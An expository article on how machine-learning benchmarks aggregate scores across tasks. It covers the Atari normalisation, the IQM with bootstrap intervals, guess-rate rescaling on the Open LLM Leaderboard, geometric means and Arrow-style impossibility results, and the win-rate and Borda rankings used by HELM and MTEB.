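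The work that distinguished Agent57 adds little to the uncapped mean. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. Going from random to human level on Skiing adds 100/57 points, or less than 2, to a mean in the thousands. R2D2 (bandit), an older agent upgraded with Agent57's method of choosing how much to explore, has a higher mean and median than Agent57 but falls short of the human baseline on three games.

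For Agent57, Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs and reported the highest score that this average reached during training, whereas the MuZero figures come from the MuZero paper. Agarwal and colleagues warn against comparing maxima like these with scores from the end of training. In one of their tests, the difference between the two procedures was larger than the difference between the algorithms.

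### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the normalised scores from all training runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 have a mean of 6, a median of 1.5 and an IQM of 1.25, which is the average of 0, 1, 2 and 2. If the 40 fell to 4, the mean would drop to 1.5, but the median and IQM would not change. If one of the zeros rose to 1, the IQM would rise to 1.5 and the median would stay at 1.5.

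The IQM still discards an agent's worst results if they make up less than a quarter of the total. MuZero's six failures are about a tenth of its games, so the IQM would discard them all. The optimality gap does count them. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend it as a robust alternative to the mean. If no scores are negative and the target is 1, the gap is one minus the capped mean.

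Their main concern is the effect of chance on the results. Training the same algorithm twice produces different scores, because the network starts from random values and the agent explores at random. The variation can be very large. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, for example, reports a score of 87,793 ± 104,612 for its own agent on Bank Heist. But training an algorithm five times on each of more than 50 games took over 1,000 days of GPU time, and papers typically relied on three to ten runs per game.

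To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play per game. They drew small samples from these runs to see how much a published median might vary. It took 50 to 100 runs to reduce the uncertainty to an acceptable level. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, contrary to the published medians. Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of its average lead over a competitor.

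They propose using a stratified bootstrap to report an interval instead of a single figure. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the aggregate score from this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. In their tests this worked well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. The IQM gave much narrower intervals than the median from the same number of runs.

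The method is still in use. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the IQM with intervals from 2,000 resamples, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals for comparing aggregates across tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends them as a default but notes that they generally need more data to be tight.

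These intervals cover the variation between training runs. Every resample contains the same games and the same human and random scores, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the order would stay the same with different games or a better human tester. The intervals also don't show which aggregate to use. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined agents trained on 200 million frames, the order depended on whether they used the median or the IQM.

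They also propose an ordinal measure, the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. On the Procgen benchmark, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating PLR, although its developers had claimed an improvement. This measure needs no normalisation, but it can produce a Condorcet cycle, as it would on the earlier tasks P, Q and R.

### Rescaling from the guess rate

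Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, replaced its Open LLM Leaderboard with a second version in 2024. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the old tests, that some models had probably seen test questions in training, and that some tests contained errors. The new version had six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MuSR requires reasoning over long texts, IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and BBH combines 23 difficult tasks.

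The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw scores. The second rescaled them so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100. The formula is 100 × (raw − g) / (100 − g), where g is the percentage expected from guessing. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, any score below g becomes 0. For questions with two options, g is 50, so each raw point above 50 adds two points to the normalised score.

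As on Atari, the subtraction cancels when two models are both above the guess rate, and the denominator acts as a weight. The last column shows how much one extra raw point adds to a benchmark's normalised score:

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Value of one raw point |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and IFEval | 0 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 1.11 |
| GPQA | 25 | 1.33 |
| MuSR (three subtasks) | 20, 33 and 50 | 1.58, if all three rise together |

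Hugging Face acknowledges that the change amounts to reweighting the benchmarks. This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model G scores 30 on a test with written answers and 70 on a test with two options, while model H scores 20 and 78. The raw means are 50 for G and 49 for H. After rescaling, the two-option scores become 40 and 56, and H leads with a mean of 38 to G's 35.

Hugging Face illustrates the change with a reversal that has a different cause, the rule that sets scores below chance to 0. One model scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, and the other scores 10 and 40. The first model has the higher raw mean, 26 to 25. The official formula turns 52 into 4 and 40 into 0, so the second model wins by 5 to 2. (The post prints slightly different normalised values, with the same winner.) Without the rule, 40 would become −20, and the first model would win by 2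 to −5.

The floor is reasonable, since a score of 40 on a two-option test is probably due to bad luck rather than a special lack of ability. But it removes only bad luck. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions will often score above 50 and keep those points, so its expected normalised score is about 4 instead of 0. Rescaling also multiplies chance variation by the same factor as real differences. This matters on MuSR, where few models did better than random when the leaderboard opened and a raw point is worth more than on any other benchmark in the table.

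The effect on particular models can be substantial. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, second on the new leaderboard at launch, had a normalised GPQA score of 4.92, against 19.67 for the version without instruction training. This gap, about 11 points in raw scores, lowers the instruction-trained model's overall average by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 if raw scores were averaged.

Weighting the rescaled benchmarks equally did not give them equal influence on a model's total either. The forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* quotes the published results for the older Llama-2-7b. The model averaged 8.72, and its IFEval score of 25.19 made up almost half of its total. It scored 2.24 on GPQA, which means a raw score of less than 27 per cent on a test where guessing yields 25.

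The rescaling's effect on the overall ranking is hard to measure because the benchmarks changed at the same time. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places between the two versions. Correcting even one benchmark could change the ranking substantially. The newsletter *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, a secondary source, reports that Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected some correct MATH answers over their formatting. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, which added less than 0.8 points to the overall average, yet some models moved more than 200 places.

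Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. In the announcement on 14 March, burtenshaw called it "completed" and directed readers to community-built leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, which relies on users' judgements, and one for models that work with images. This suggests that more specialised rankings had taken over its role. When the leaderboard launched, Hugging Face had already advised people with a particular use in mind to look at the separate benchmarks as well as the average.

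### When the reference decides the winner

Random guessing and a perfect score do not depend on who enters the competition. Some researchers instead divide every score by the score of one particular competitor. Two models and two tasks are enough to show the problem:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean ratio to X | Mean ratio to Y | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.25 | 20 |
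| Y | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 1 | 20 |

Y scores 2 on the first task and 0.5 on the second relative to X, for a mean of 1.25. X scores 0.5 and 2 relative to Y, which also gives a mean of 1.25, so each model comes out 25 per cent ahead when the other is the reference.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommend the geometric mean for normalised results. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. Dividing all scores on a task by the same number divides every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the choice of reference cannot affect the order, and the two models here tie whichever reference is used.

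Dividing each algorithm's scores by those of a reference algorithm and taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios puts the reference at a systematic disadvantage. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never lower than their geometric mean, so a rival with the same geometric mean score as the reference always has an average ratio of at least 1. Procgen researchers commonly divided scores by those of PPO, which most of the newer methods build on. This makes gains over PPO look larger than they would under the geometric mean. Agarwal and colleagues found that a small fraction of the tasks largely determined these averages, and recommended scaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

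The geometric mean has its own critics. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that it is consistent but "consistently wrong". He used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which three processors run two programs that make up 60 and 40 per cent of the workload:

| Processor | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted mean time | Weighted geometric mean |
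|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Lower is better. Processor Y has the best geometric mean but takes the longest to run both programs. Smith advised adding up the times first and normalising only the total, if at all. That works because both times are measured in seconds. Atari scores have no common unit, since a point on Boxing doesn't measure the same thing as a point on Atlantis.

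The geometric mean also needs positive scores and a meaningful zero. If a test's designers subtract 5 points from every score in the example with models X and Y, perhaps to correct for guessing, Y leads by 15 to 13.2. If they add 10 points instead, X leads by 31.6 to 30. On Skiing, where even perfect play gets a negative score, it makes no sense to call one agent twice as good as another. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, which is an extreme penalty for doing badly on one task.

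### Which comparisons support which rule

Sen proved in 1970 that numerical scores alone do not remove Arrow's impossibility. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose each task has its own scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. Under IIA, a rule that compares models A and B can use only their two scores on each task. On T1 of the original four-task example, these were 95 and 40. Changing the zero and unit can turn them into 51 and 50, or any other pair in the same order, without changing what the scale measures. A rule that gives the same result for every version can therefore use only the fact that A is ahead, which is exactly the information Arrow allowed.

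With a third model, C, the gap between A and B can be divided by the gap between B and C, and the result is the same whatever the zero and unit. But IIA rules out using C to compare A and B. Normalising works around this by treating the reference points as extra candidates, as in the human-normalised score, which is also one gap divided by another. Adding a model cannot change the order of the others if the reference points are fixed, but it can if they come from the competing models. Suppose a leaderboard divides each score by the best score on that task, then averages the results. If X scores 10 on the first task and 40 on the second, and Y scores 20 on both, they tie at 0.75. If a third model enters with 0 on the first task and 100 on the second, Y leads by 0.6 to 0.45. If it enters with 100 on the first and 0 on the second, X leads by 0.55 to 0.35.

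To use the scores without extra candidates, the designer of a benchmark has to know something about how the scales of different tasks relate:

| What is meaningful | Rule that it supports |
|---|---|
| Differences within each task only | None that meets all of Arrow's conditions |
| Differences across tasks: a gain of 5 here is larger than a gain of 3 there | A weighted sum, or the mean if all tasks count equally |
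| Levels across tasks: a 40 here is better than a 35 there | The minimum, under two further conditions |
| Ratios within each task, with all scores positive | The geometric mean |

The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) proved the result for sums. Roberts explains that if only levels are comparable, the rule must rank each alternative by just one of its scores. If the rule treats all tasks alike, that score has a fixed position, such as the lowest or the second lowest. If the rule must also give a lower score at least as much weight as a higher one, it must use the lowest. The geometric mean does not need units that are comparable across tasks, because multiplying one task's scores by a constant changes every model's result by the same factor. Tsui and Weymark study such scales in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (1997).

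Benchmarks that mix tasks scored on different kinds of scale are harder to aggregate. Khmelnitskaya's *Social welfare functions for different subgroup utility scales* examines groups of people whose welfare is measurable on different kinds of scale and can't be compared between groups. If at most one group has a scale with a meaningful zero or a meaningful unit, a single group's views determine the result completely. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a ranking that depends on only one group of tasks.

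Some reasonable rules cannot be used even when both levels and differences are comparable. Roberts gives the example of a rule that counts scores of 8 and 14 as equal to 10 and 10. Stretching the common scale around 10 turns 8 and 14 into 6 and 18, so the rule must also count 6 and 18 as equal to 10 and 10. The rule therefore cannot penalise imbalance more heavily as the imbalance grows. A designer who wants such a penalty needs a fixed point with the same meaning on every task. Anyone who uses the capped Atari mean assumes that human level is such a point.

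### What a normaliser has to justify

Every linear normaliser sets an exchange rate between tasks. Y leads X by 10 points on the first task and trails by 20 on the second, so Y should win if a point on the first task is worth more than two on the second, and lose if it is worth less. Dividing by X's scores makes a point on the first task worth four on the second, and dividing by Y's makes them equal, but either procedure provides no reason for its rate.

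Averaging these scores assumes that the distance between the reference points is worth the same on every task, and that assumption needs an argument. For Atari, it means that going from random to human play is an equal achievement on Skiing and on Boxing, although the size of that step depends on how well a particular tester played. Badia and colleagues mention criticism that the human scores understate what people can do. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, it means that one per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score has the same value on GPQA as on IFEval. The guess rate is the score of a model with no relevant ability, but it does not show how much the points above it are worth.

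The argument also has to cover the range of scores that models reach. An uncapped Atari mean is justified only if each further multiple of the human margin is worth as much as the first, and a capped mean only if further gains are worth nothing. Neither condition is very plausible. A measure that gave diminishing credit above human level would probably fit most purposes better, though its designer would have to defend the rate at which the credit falls.

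Even if nobody can defend a precise rate, an evaluator can still work out the range of rates over which a ranking holds. X stays ahead of Y as long as a point on the first task is worth less than two points on the second, and many users could judge whether that is true for them without choosing an exact rate. A model that leads on every task ranks first at any positive rate.

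## HELM and MTEB: ranking models by wins

Designers can avoid deciding how much a point on one task is worth on another if they ignore the sizes of the scores and count only which model did better. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models took this approach in its HELM benchmark, released in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports results for 30 language models on 16 core scenarios (HELM's term for tasks). For each metric, such as accuracy or toxicity, it compares the models by mean win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90 per cent of its comparisons on accuracy.

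"Accuracy" covered several kinds of score. Multiple-choice scenarios used the percentage of correct answers, some question-answering scenarios used F1, and search scenarios measured how high the first relevant passage ranked in the results. A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced a smaller version of the benchmark in *HELM Lite* and explained why they ranked models by wins. A plain average is easy to understand, but they considered averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". A win means the same thing whatever the units. They acknowledged that nobody can interpret a mean win rate in isolation, because it depends on the full set of models being compared.

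Without ties, the average win rate over all the models is always 50 per cent. If every model gained ten points on every scenario, no win rate would change. A model's win rate also falls when stronger models are added to the list, even though its own answers stay the same. The size of a lead doesn't affect the win rate. In 2022 text-davinci-002 got one win for beating the runner-up by 62.0 to 35.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and also one win for beating the runner-up by 38.9 to 38.5 on one version of NaturalQuestions.

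### One ranking under three names

Mean win rate, mean rank and Borda count look like different rules, but without ties they always produce the same ranking. Take m models and n tasks, and let r(i, j) be the rank of model i on task j, with 1 for the best. Model i then beats m − r(i, j) rivals on that task. Adding this up over all the tasks gives

Borda points of i = n × (m − mean rank of i)

Each model takes part in n × (m − 1) comparisons, so dividing by that number gives

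mean win rate of i = (m − mean rank of i) / (m − 1)

Since m and n are the same for every model, a model with more Borda points always has a higher win rate and a better mean rank. In the original four-task example, B has 6 of 8 possible points, a win rate of 0.75 and a mean rank of 1.5. C has 4 points, a win rate of 0.5 and a mean rank of 2. A has 2 points, a win rate of 0.25 and a mean rank of 2.5.

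Ties can break the equivalence. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) gives HELM's formula, which counts only strict wins, so neither model gets credit for a tie. Suppose A and C tie for first place on one task, ahead of B, and tie for last place on another, behind B. B then ranks first by strict wins, with two, while A and C have one each. But all three models have a mean rank of 2, because tied models share the average of the places they occupy. Giving each model half a point for a tie restores the equivalence. Exact ties are most likely on small test sets and on tasks that nearly every model has mastered.

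### A fourth model that breaks a tie

The nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, mentioned earlier, shows in detail how a new model can change the order of two others. Models L1, L2 and L3 have these orders, best first, before and after L4 joins:

| Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2, L4, L3 |
| 5 to 7 | L2, L3, L1 | L2, L4, L3, L1 |
| 8 and 9 | L3, L1, L2 | L3, L1, L2, L4 |

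No task changes its order of L1, L2 and L3. The wins, however, are as follows:

| Model | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4×2 + 3×0 + 2×1 = 10 | 4×3 + 3×0 + 2×2 = 16 |
| L2 | 4×1 + 3×2 + 2×0 = 10 | 4×2 + 3×3 + 2×1 = 19 |
| L3 | 4×0 + 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | 4×0 + 3×1 + 2×3 = 9 |
| L4 | – | 4×1 + 3×2 + 2×0 = 10 |

L1 and L2 were tied, and now L2 leads. The paper prints 17 wins for L1, but the total confirms that the correct number is 16. Four models form six pairs, so nine tasks produce 54 wins, which is the sum of 16, 19, 9 and 10.

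L2 beats L4 on all nine tasks, while L1 beats it on only six, because L4 ranks between L2 and L1 on tasks 5 to 7. A new model changes the gap in wins between L1 and L2 only on tasks where it ranks between them, and on each of those the better of the two gains one win on the other. L2 can therefore gain at most three wins on L1 from each new model, one for each task on which it already beats L1, but any number of models can be added. Three more in the same positions as L4 would increase L2's lead to 12 wins, even though L1 beats L2 on six of the nine tasks.

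This is a simple failure of IIA. Pairwise majority could not rank the three original models, because they form a Condorcet cycle: L1 beats L2 by six tasks to three, L2 beats L3 by seven to two, and L3 beats L1 by five to four.

### Mean ranks in the comparison of classifiers

Statisticians knew about this problem long before HELM. Machine-learning researchers often need to decide whether one algorithm is better than another over many datasets or the difference is due to chance. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a second test compares the mean ranks of each pair. Like the win rate, the Friedman test is attractive because it doesn't require scores on different datasets to be comparable and because extreme scores have little effect on it.

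Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the verdict on two algorithms can depend on which others are in the experiment. One of their examples has five algorithms and 20 datasets:

| Algorithm | Score on datasets 1 to 10 | Score on datasets 11 to 20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
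| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

(The paper counts ranks from the worst algorithm upwards; here 1 is the best, as before.) A and B have the same average score, and each beats the other by 30 points on ten datasets. If they are the only algorithms, every standard test finds no difference between them. With C, D and E included, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, because all three fall between A and B on the first ten datasets, where B is ahead, and none does on the last ten. A difference is significant in this test if it exceeds z × √(m(m + 1)/6n), where z depends on the number of comparisons and is 2.807 here. With five algorithms (m) and 20 datasets (n), the threshold is about 1.4, so B counts as significantly better than A.

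Other algorithms can also hide a real difference. The threshold grows with m, the number of algorithms, because the formula assumes that chance could have put them in any order. In a second example, B is truly better than A, and three further algorithms are far better than both. These three never come between A and B, so they leave the gap in mean rank unchanged, but they make the threshold √5 times as high. A test that uses only the results of A and B detects the difference 94 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the test on mean ranks.

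The problem also arises with real algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. They compared these two alongside each possible pair of the other five classifiers. The test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes in seven of the ten cases, but not in the other three. They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 for the two, regardless of which other classifiers were included.

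Their advice solves the problem for a single pair of models, but the results of several pairwise comparisons may not form a ranking. Suppose each of the three orders in the earlier table of tasks P, Q and R occurs on 30 of 90 datasets. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 60 to 30, and all three results are significant under a sign test.

A researcher can exploit the dependence on other algorithms without meaning to. Benavoli and colleagues describe a paper that compares a new algorithm with an established rival and includes several weaker variants of the new one, as papers often do. When the rival wins on a dataset, it ranks one place above the new algorithm. When the new algorithm wins, its variants can rank above the rival too. If there are three variants and all of them do so, the new algorithm finishes four places ahead of the rival. It then needs to win on only slightly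 more than a fifth of the datasets to have the better mean rank.

### How reliable HELM's ranking was

The smaller models in a language model family have the same effect as those weaker variants. Perlitz and colleagues analysed 37 models' scores on HELM's 16 core scenarios and found that the order of the top two, text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, depended on whether the list included Cohere Medium. They explain that a model slightly better than another at everything beats it on every scenario, while other models beat it on only some. They expect this to be common because developers now usually release several sizes of a model at once, and the sizes tend to share the same strengths.

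They give a small example with three scenarios. One model scores 10, 10 and 10, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model wins two of the three scenarios and has the higher mean. Adding a third model that scores 9, 9 and 9 gives both original models a win rate of two-thirds. Adding a fourth with the same scores as the third puts the first model ahead, by 7/9 to 6/9. This happens because the added models lose to the first model on every scenario but beat the second on the scenario where it scores 8.

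How HELM groups datasets also affects the ranking. Some scenarios contain several datasets, and HELM averages a model's scores within each scenario before comparing it with other models. Suppose one model scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four datasets and another scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each wins twice, so they tie. If HELM combines the first two datasets into one scenario, the second model wins by two to one. (The paper says the first model benefits, but it counts one win and two losses for that model.) Grouping is meant to prevent several similar datasets from giving one skill too much weight, but Perlitz and colleagues found that model rankings were no more similar between datasets in the same scenario than between datasets from different scenarios. When they treated each dataset as a separate task, the chance that a new sample would reverse the order of a pair of top models fell from 22 to 14 per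 cent.

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of scenarios, by repeatedly drawing 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, with replacement, and recomputing the results. The ranking, the scores and the winner were quite likely to change. The choice of questions within each scenario mattered much less. The ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the questions, although neighbouring models often swapped places even with all the questions. They concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM.

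The result for Cohere Medium counts directly against the win rate, since a third model cannot affect the order of two others under the mean. The evidence on scenarios is harder to interpret. A draw of 16 scenarios with replacement contains only about ten different ones on average, so each draw omits a large part of the benchmark. With so few varied tasks, any rule's rankings would probably change from draw to draw, and the tests don't compare the win rate with the mean. When Colombo and colleagues randomly dropped tasks from other benchmarks, the Borda ranking changed less than the ranking by mean score. The small number of scenarios may therefore explain more of the instability than the choice of rule does.

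### Small gaps on nearly saturated tasks

A win rate also gives small differences a large effect when models are bunched together. This happens on nearly saturated tasks, where most models are close to the highest possible score. Suppose 20 models take two tests of 1,000 questions each. On the first test their scores are evenly spread from 96 to 98 per cent, and on the second from 20 to 90 per cent:

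| | Nearly saturated test | Unsaturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring models | 0.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Standard error of a typical score | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Places gained by one standard error of luck | about 5 | usually 0 or 1 |

In a benchmark of ten such tasks, each model has 190 comparisons. Enough luck on the saturated test to win five more of them would raise a model's mean win rate by 2.6 percentage points but its mean score by only 0.05 points.

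This is because ranks run from 1 to 20 on both tests. Ranking stretches the two-point range of the first test until it counts as much as the 70-point range of the second, and it stretches chance variation along with real differences. In this respect it works like a normalised average whose reference points come from the competing models. The saturated test has little influence on the mean, by contrast, because its scores are so close. Ranking prevents a task with an unusually wide range, such as CoLA on GLUE, from dominating the result, but it also gives a task that barely separates the models the same spread as one that separates them well.

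Small differences near the maximum can matter. A model that improves from 98 to 99 per cent makes half as many errors, which may be important to someone who uses it a million times a day. A win rate cannot distinguish this improvement from a lucky guess on one question, because both can produce the same change in rank.

HELM's toxicity results illustrate the problem. On both versions of NaturalQuestions and on QuAC, a set of conversational questions, every model produced toxic text less than 1 per cent of the time. Models therefore differed by less than a percentage point on these scenarios, but each difference counted as a full win or loss. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that the model T0++ did worst in these comparisons. That result alone does not show whether its output was often toxic or only slightly more often toxic than other models' output.

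The choice of examples in the prompt can also change a model's score by more than the gap between models. HELM showed each model a few worked examples before the test questions and repeated the evaluation with three sets of examples. On the version of NaturalQuestions that supplies a relevant passage, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636, depending on the set. Scores varied unusually widely in this scenario, and for most models the typical range was below 0.03. But even a range of 0.03, or 3 points, is several times the 0.4-point lead of text-davinci-002 on the other version of NaturalQuestions.

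### HELM's return to the mean

In March 2025 the Stanford team released a new leaderboard that ranks models by mean score. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang give two reasons for abandoning the win rate. First, a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, a disadvantage that Liang and colleagues had acknowledged when they defended the win rate. Second, when scores are close together, small variations can reverse ranks.

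The new leaderboard also had less need for a rule that ignores units. It covers 22 models on five scenarios. Four of these use some form of accuracy: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level mathematics problems. The fifth, WildBench, tests conversation, and three language models rate the answers from 1 to 10. The team rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so a 7 becomes 0.67. The team also considered whether a scenario was saturated when choosing which to include.

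Rescaling WildBench determines how much its scores count relative to the other scenarios, just as the normalisers for Atari did for its games. One point from the judges counts as much as 11 percentage points of accuracy on any other scenario, and nothing in the data shows that this is the right ratio. The leaderboard also doesn't correct the two multiple-choice tests for guessing, so a raw point on GPQA counts the same as one on IFEval, whereas on the second Open LLM Leaderboard the GPQA point counted a third more.

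In the first results after HELM returned to the mean, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 with 0.665. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's position mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH. Claude was best on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, DeepSeek on WildBench, and Palmyra-X-004 was best on IFEval despite a mean of only 0.609. Gemini's one strong result thus made up for several weaker ones, and a count of wins might well have put Claude first. Gemini's lead of 0.005 is also smaller than the standard error of each model's mean, which is roughly 0.007 if the questions are treated as a random sample.

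But the published means show how small that lead is, which win rates would not. They also stay the same when another model is added. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so another rule change seems unlikely.

### MTEB's move to Borda count

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, moved in the opposite direction at about the same time. It tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Search engines use these models to find relevant documents. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and ranked the models by Borda count. It handled ties with the tournament version of the count, in which each tied model normally gets half a point.

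Their stated reason is that Borda count "has been shown to be more robust for comparing NLP systems", and they cite Colombo and colleagues. That evidence is weaker than the wording suggests, because the simulation's design put the mean at a disadvantage and the test with dropped tasks measured only stability. The variety of MTEB's metrics is a better argument for the change. They include accuracy and measures of how well a model groups documents and orders search results, and it would be hard to justify how many points on one metric should equal a point on another.

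Enevoldsen and colleagues publish two means beside the Borda count. The public leaderboard labels them Mean (Task), which averages over all the tasks, and Mean (TaskType), which averages within each category first. The table below has the top eight of the twelve models that they tested on the 132 tasks of the main multilingual benchmark, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Borda points | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories |
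|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1,375 (1) | 63.2 (1) | 62.1 (1) |
| GritLM-7B | 1,258 (2) | 60.9 (2) | 60.1 (2) |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 1,233 (3) | 60.3 (3) | 59.9 (3) |
| multilingual-e5-large | 1,109 (4) | 58.6 (4) | 58.2 (4) |
| multilingual-e5-base | 944 (5) | 57.0 (5) | 56.5 (5) |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 830 (6) | 52.0 (8) | 51.1 (8) |
| multilingual-e5-small | 784 (7) | 55.5 (6) | 55.2 (6) |
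| LaBSE | 719 (8) | 52.1 (7) | 51.9 (7) |

The two means rank the models in the same order, and Borda count moves only one model relative to the rest, placing multilingual-mpnet-base above multilingual-e5-small, whose mean over tasks is 3.5 points higher. The mpnet model's uneven scores across categories may explain this. It has the highest score of all twelve models on pair classification, which tests whether a model can tell if two texts match in some way, for instance as paraphrases. But it is at least 18 points behind each of the top four on matching sentences with their translations, and at least 14 points behind them on retrieval. The size of these deficits affects its mean, while Borda count reflects only how many models are ahead of it. Someone choosing a model for multilingual search would probably care about the size of the deficits.

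Classification supplies 43 of the 132 tasks, so it has about a third of the weight in the mean over tasks but only an eighth in the mean over categories. Borda count adds up points over individual tasks, so it also gives classification about a third of the weight. Benchmark designers who switch to an ordinal rule therefore still have to decide how much each skill should count. Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced the overlap between tasks by repeatedly removing the task whose results were easiest to predict from the others, unless a language or category would lose its coverage. They stopped when the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was below 0.8 for every remaining task.

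The number of tasks helps explain why Borda count suits MTEB better than it suited HELM. Each of HELM's 16 core scenarios contributes 1/16 of a model's mean win rate, so a chance reversal on one scenario has 1/16 of its effect there on the mean. On MTEB's main multilingual benchmark, each task contributes only 1/132, and many chance reversals cancel out. Having more tasks does not similarly reduce the effect of adding models. If a developer's smaller model ranks between the same two rivals on many tasks, the higher-ranked rival gains an extra point over the other on each of those tasks. By 2025 the MTEB leaderboard supported more than 300 models. Some are closely related to others, such as Octen-Embedding-8B, which its developers made by further training Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

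### Fifteen ways to rank the same embedding models

In May 2026 a study tested how far MTEB's rankings depend on the aggregation rule. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, took published scores from December 2025 and kept only open models whose developers had not trained them on the benchmark's datasets. They ranked these models separately for each language and each of nine categories, using five methods from research on decisions with several criteria:

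| Method | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | a high weighted total |
| TOPSIS | being close to the best result on each dataset and far from the worst |
| VIKOR | a small total shortfall and no very large single shortfall |
| PROMETHEE II, usual form | more wins than losses against the other models |
| PROMETHEE II, Gaussian form | the same, with more credit for larger leads |

They combined each method with three ways of weighting the datasets, which makes 15 ranking schemes. One weighting treats all datasets equally, and the other two are calculated from the score matrix, for example by giving more weight to datasets that vary widely and overlap little with the rest. With equal weights, the usual form of PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as Borda count, because it subtracts each model's losses from its wins. The Gaussian form gives almost no credit for a tiny lead, which helps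 with nearly saturated tasks. It still compares each model with all the others, so adding a model can change the order of the rest.

To test how the choice of datasets affects the rankings, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues grouped datasets whose scores had a correlation above 0.9 and chose one at random from each group. French clustering, for example, has four datasets. Three rank the models similarly enough to form one group and the fourth is in a group by itself, so each reduced set has two datasets. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues call a model robust if its rank varies little across the 15 schemes and the different sets.

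Agreement with the published MTEB leaderboard varied greatly between categories:

| Category | Correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Classification | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Matching translations | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Pair classification | 0.65 to 0.77 |
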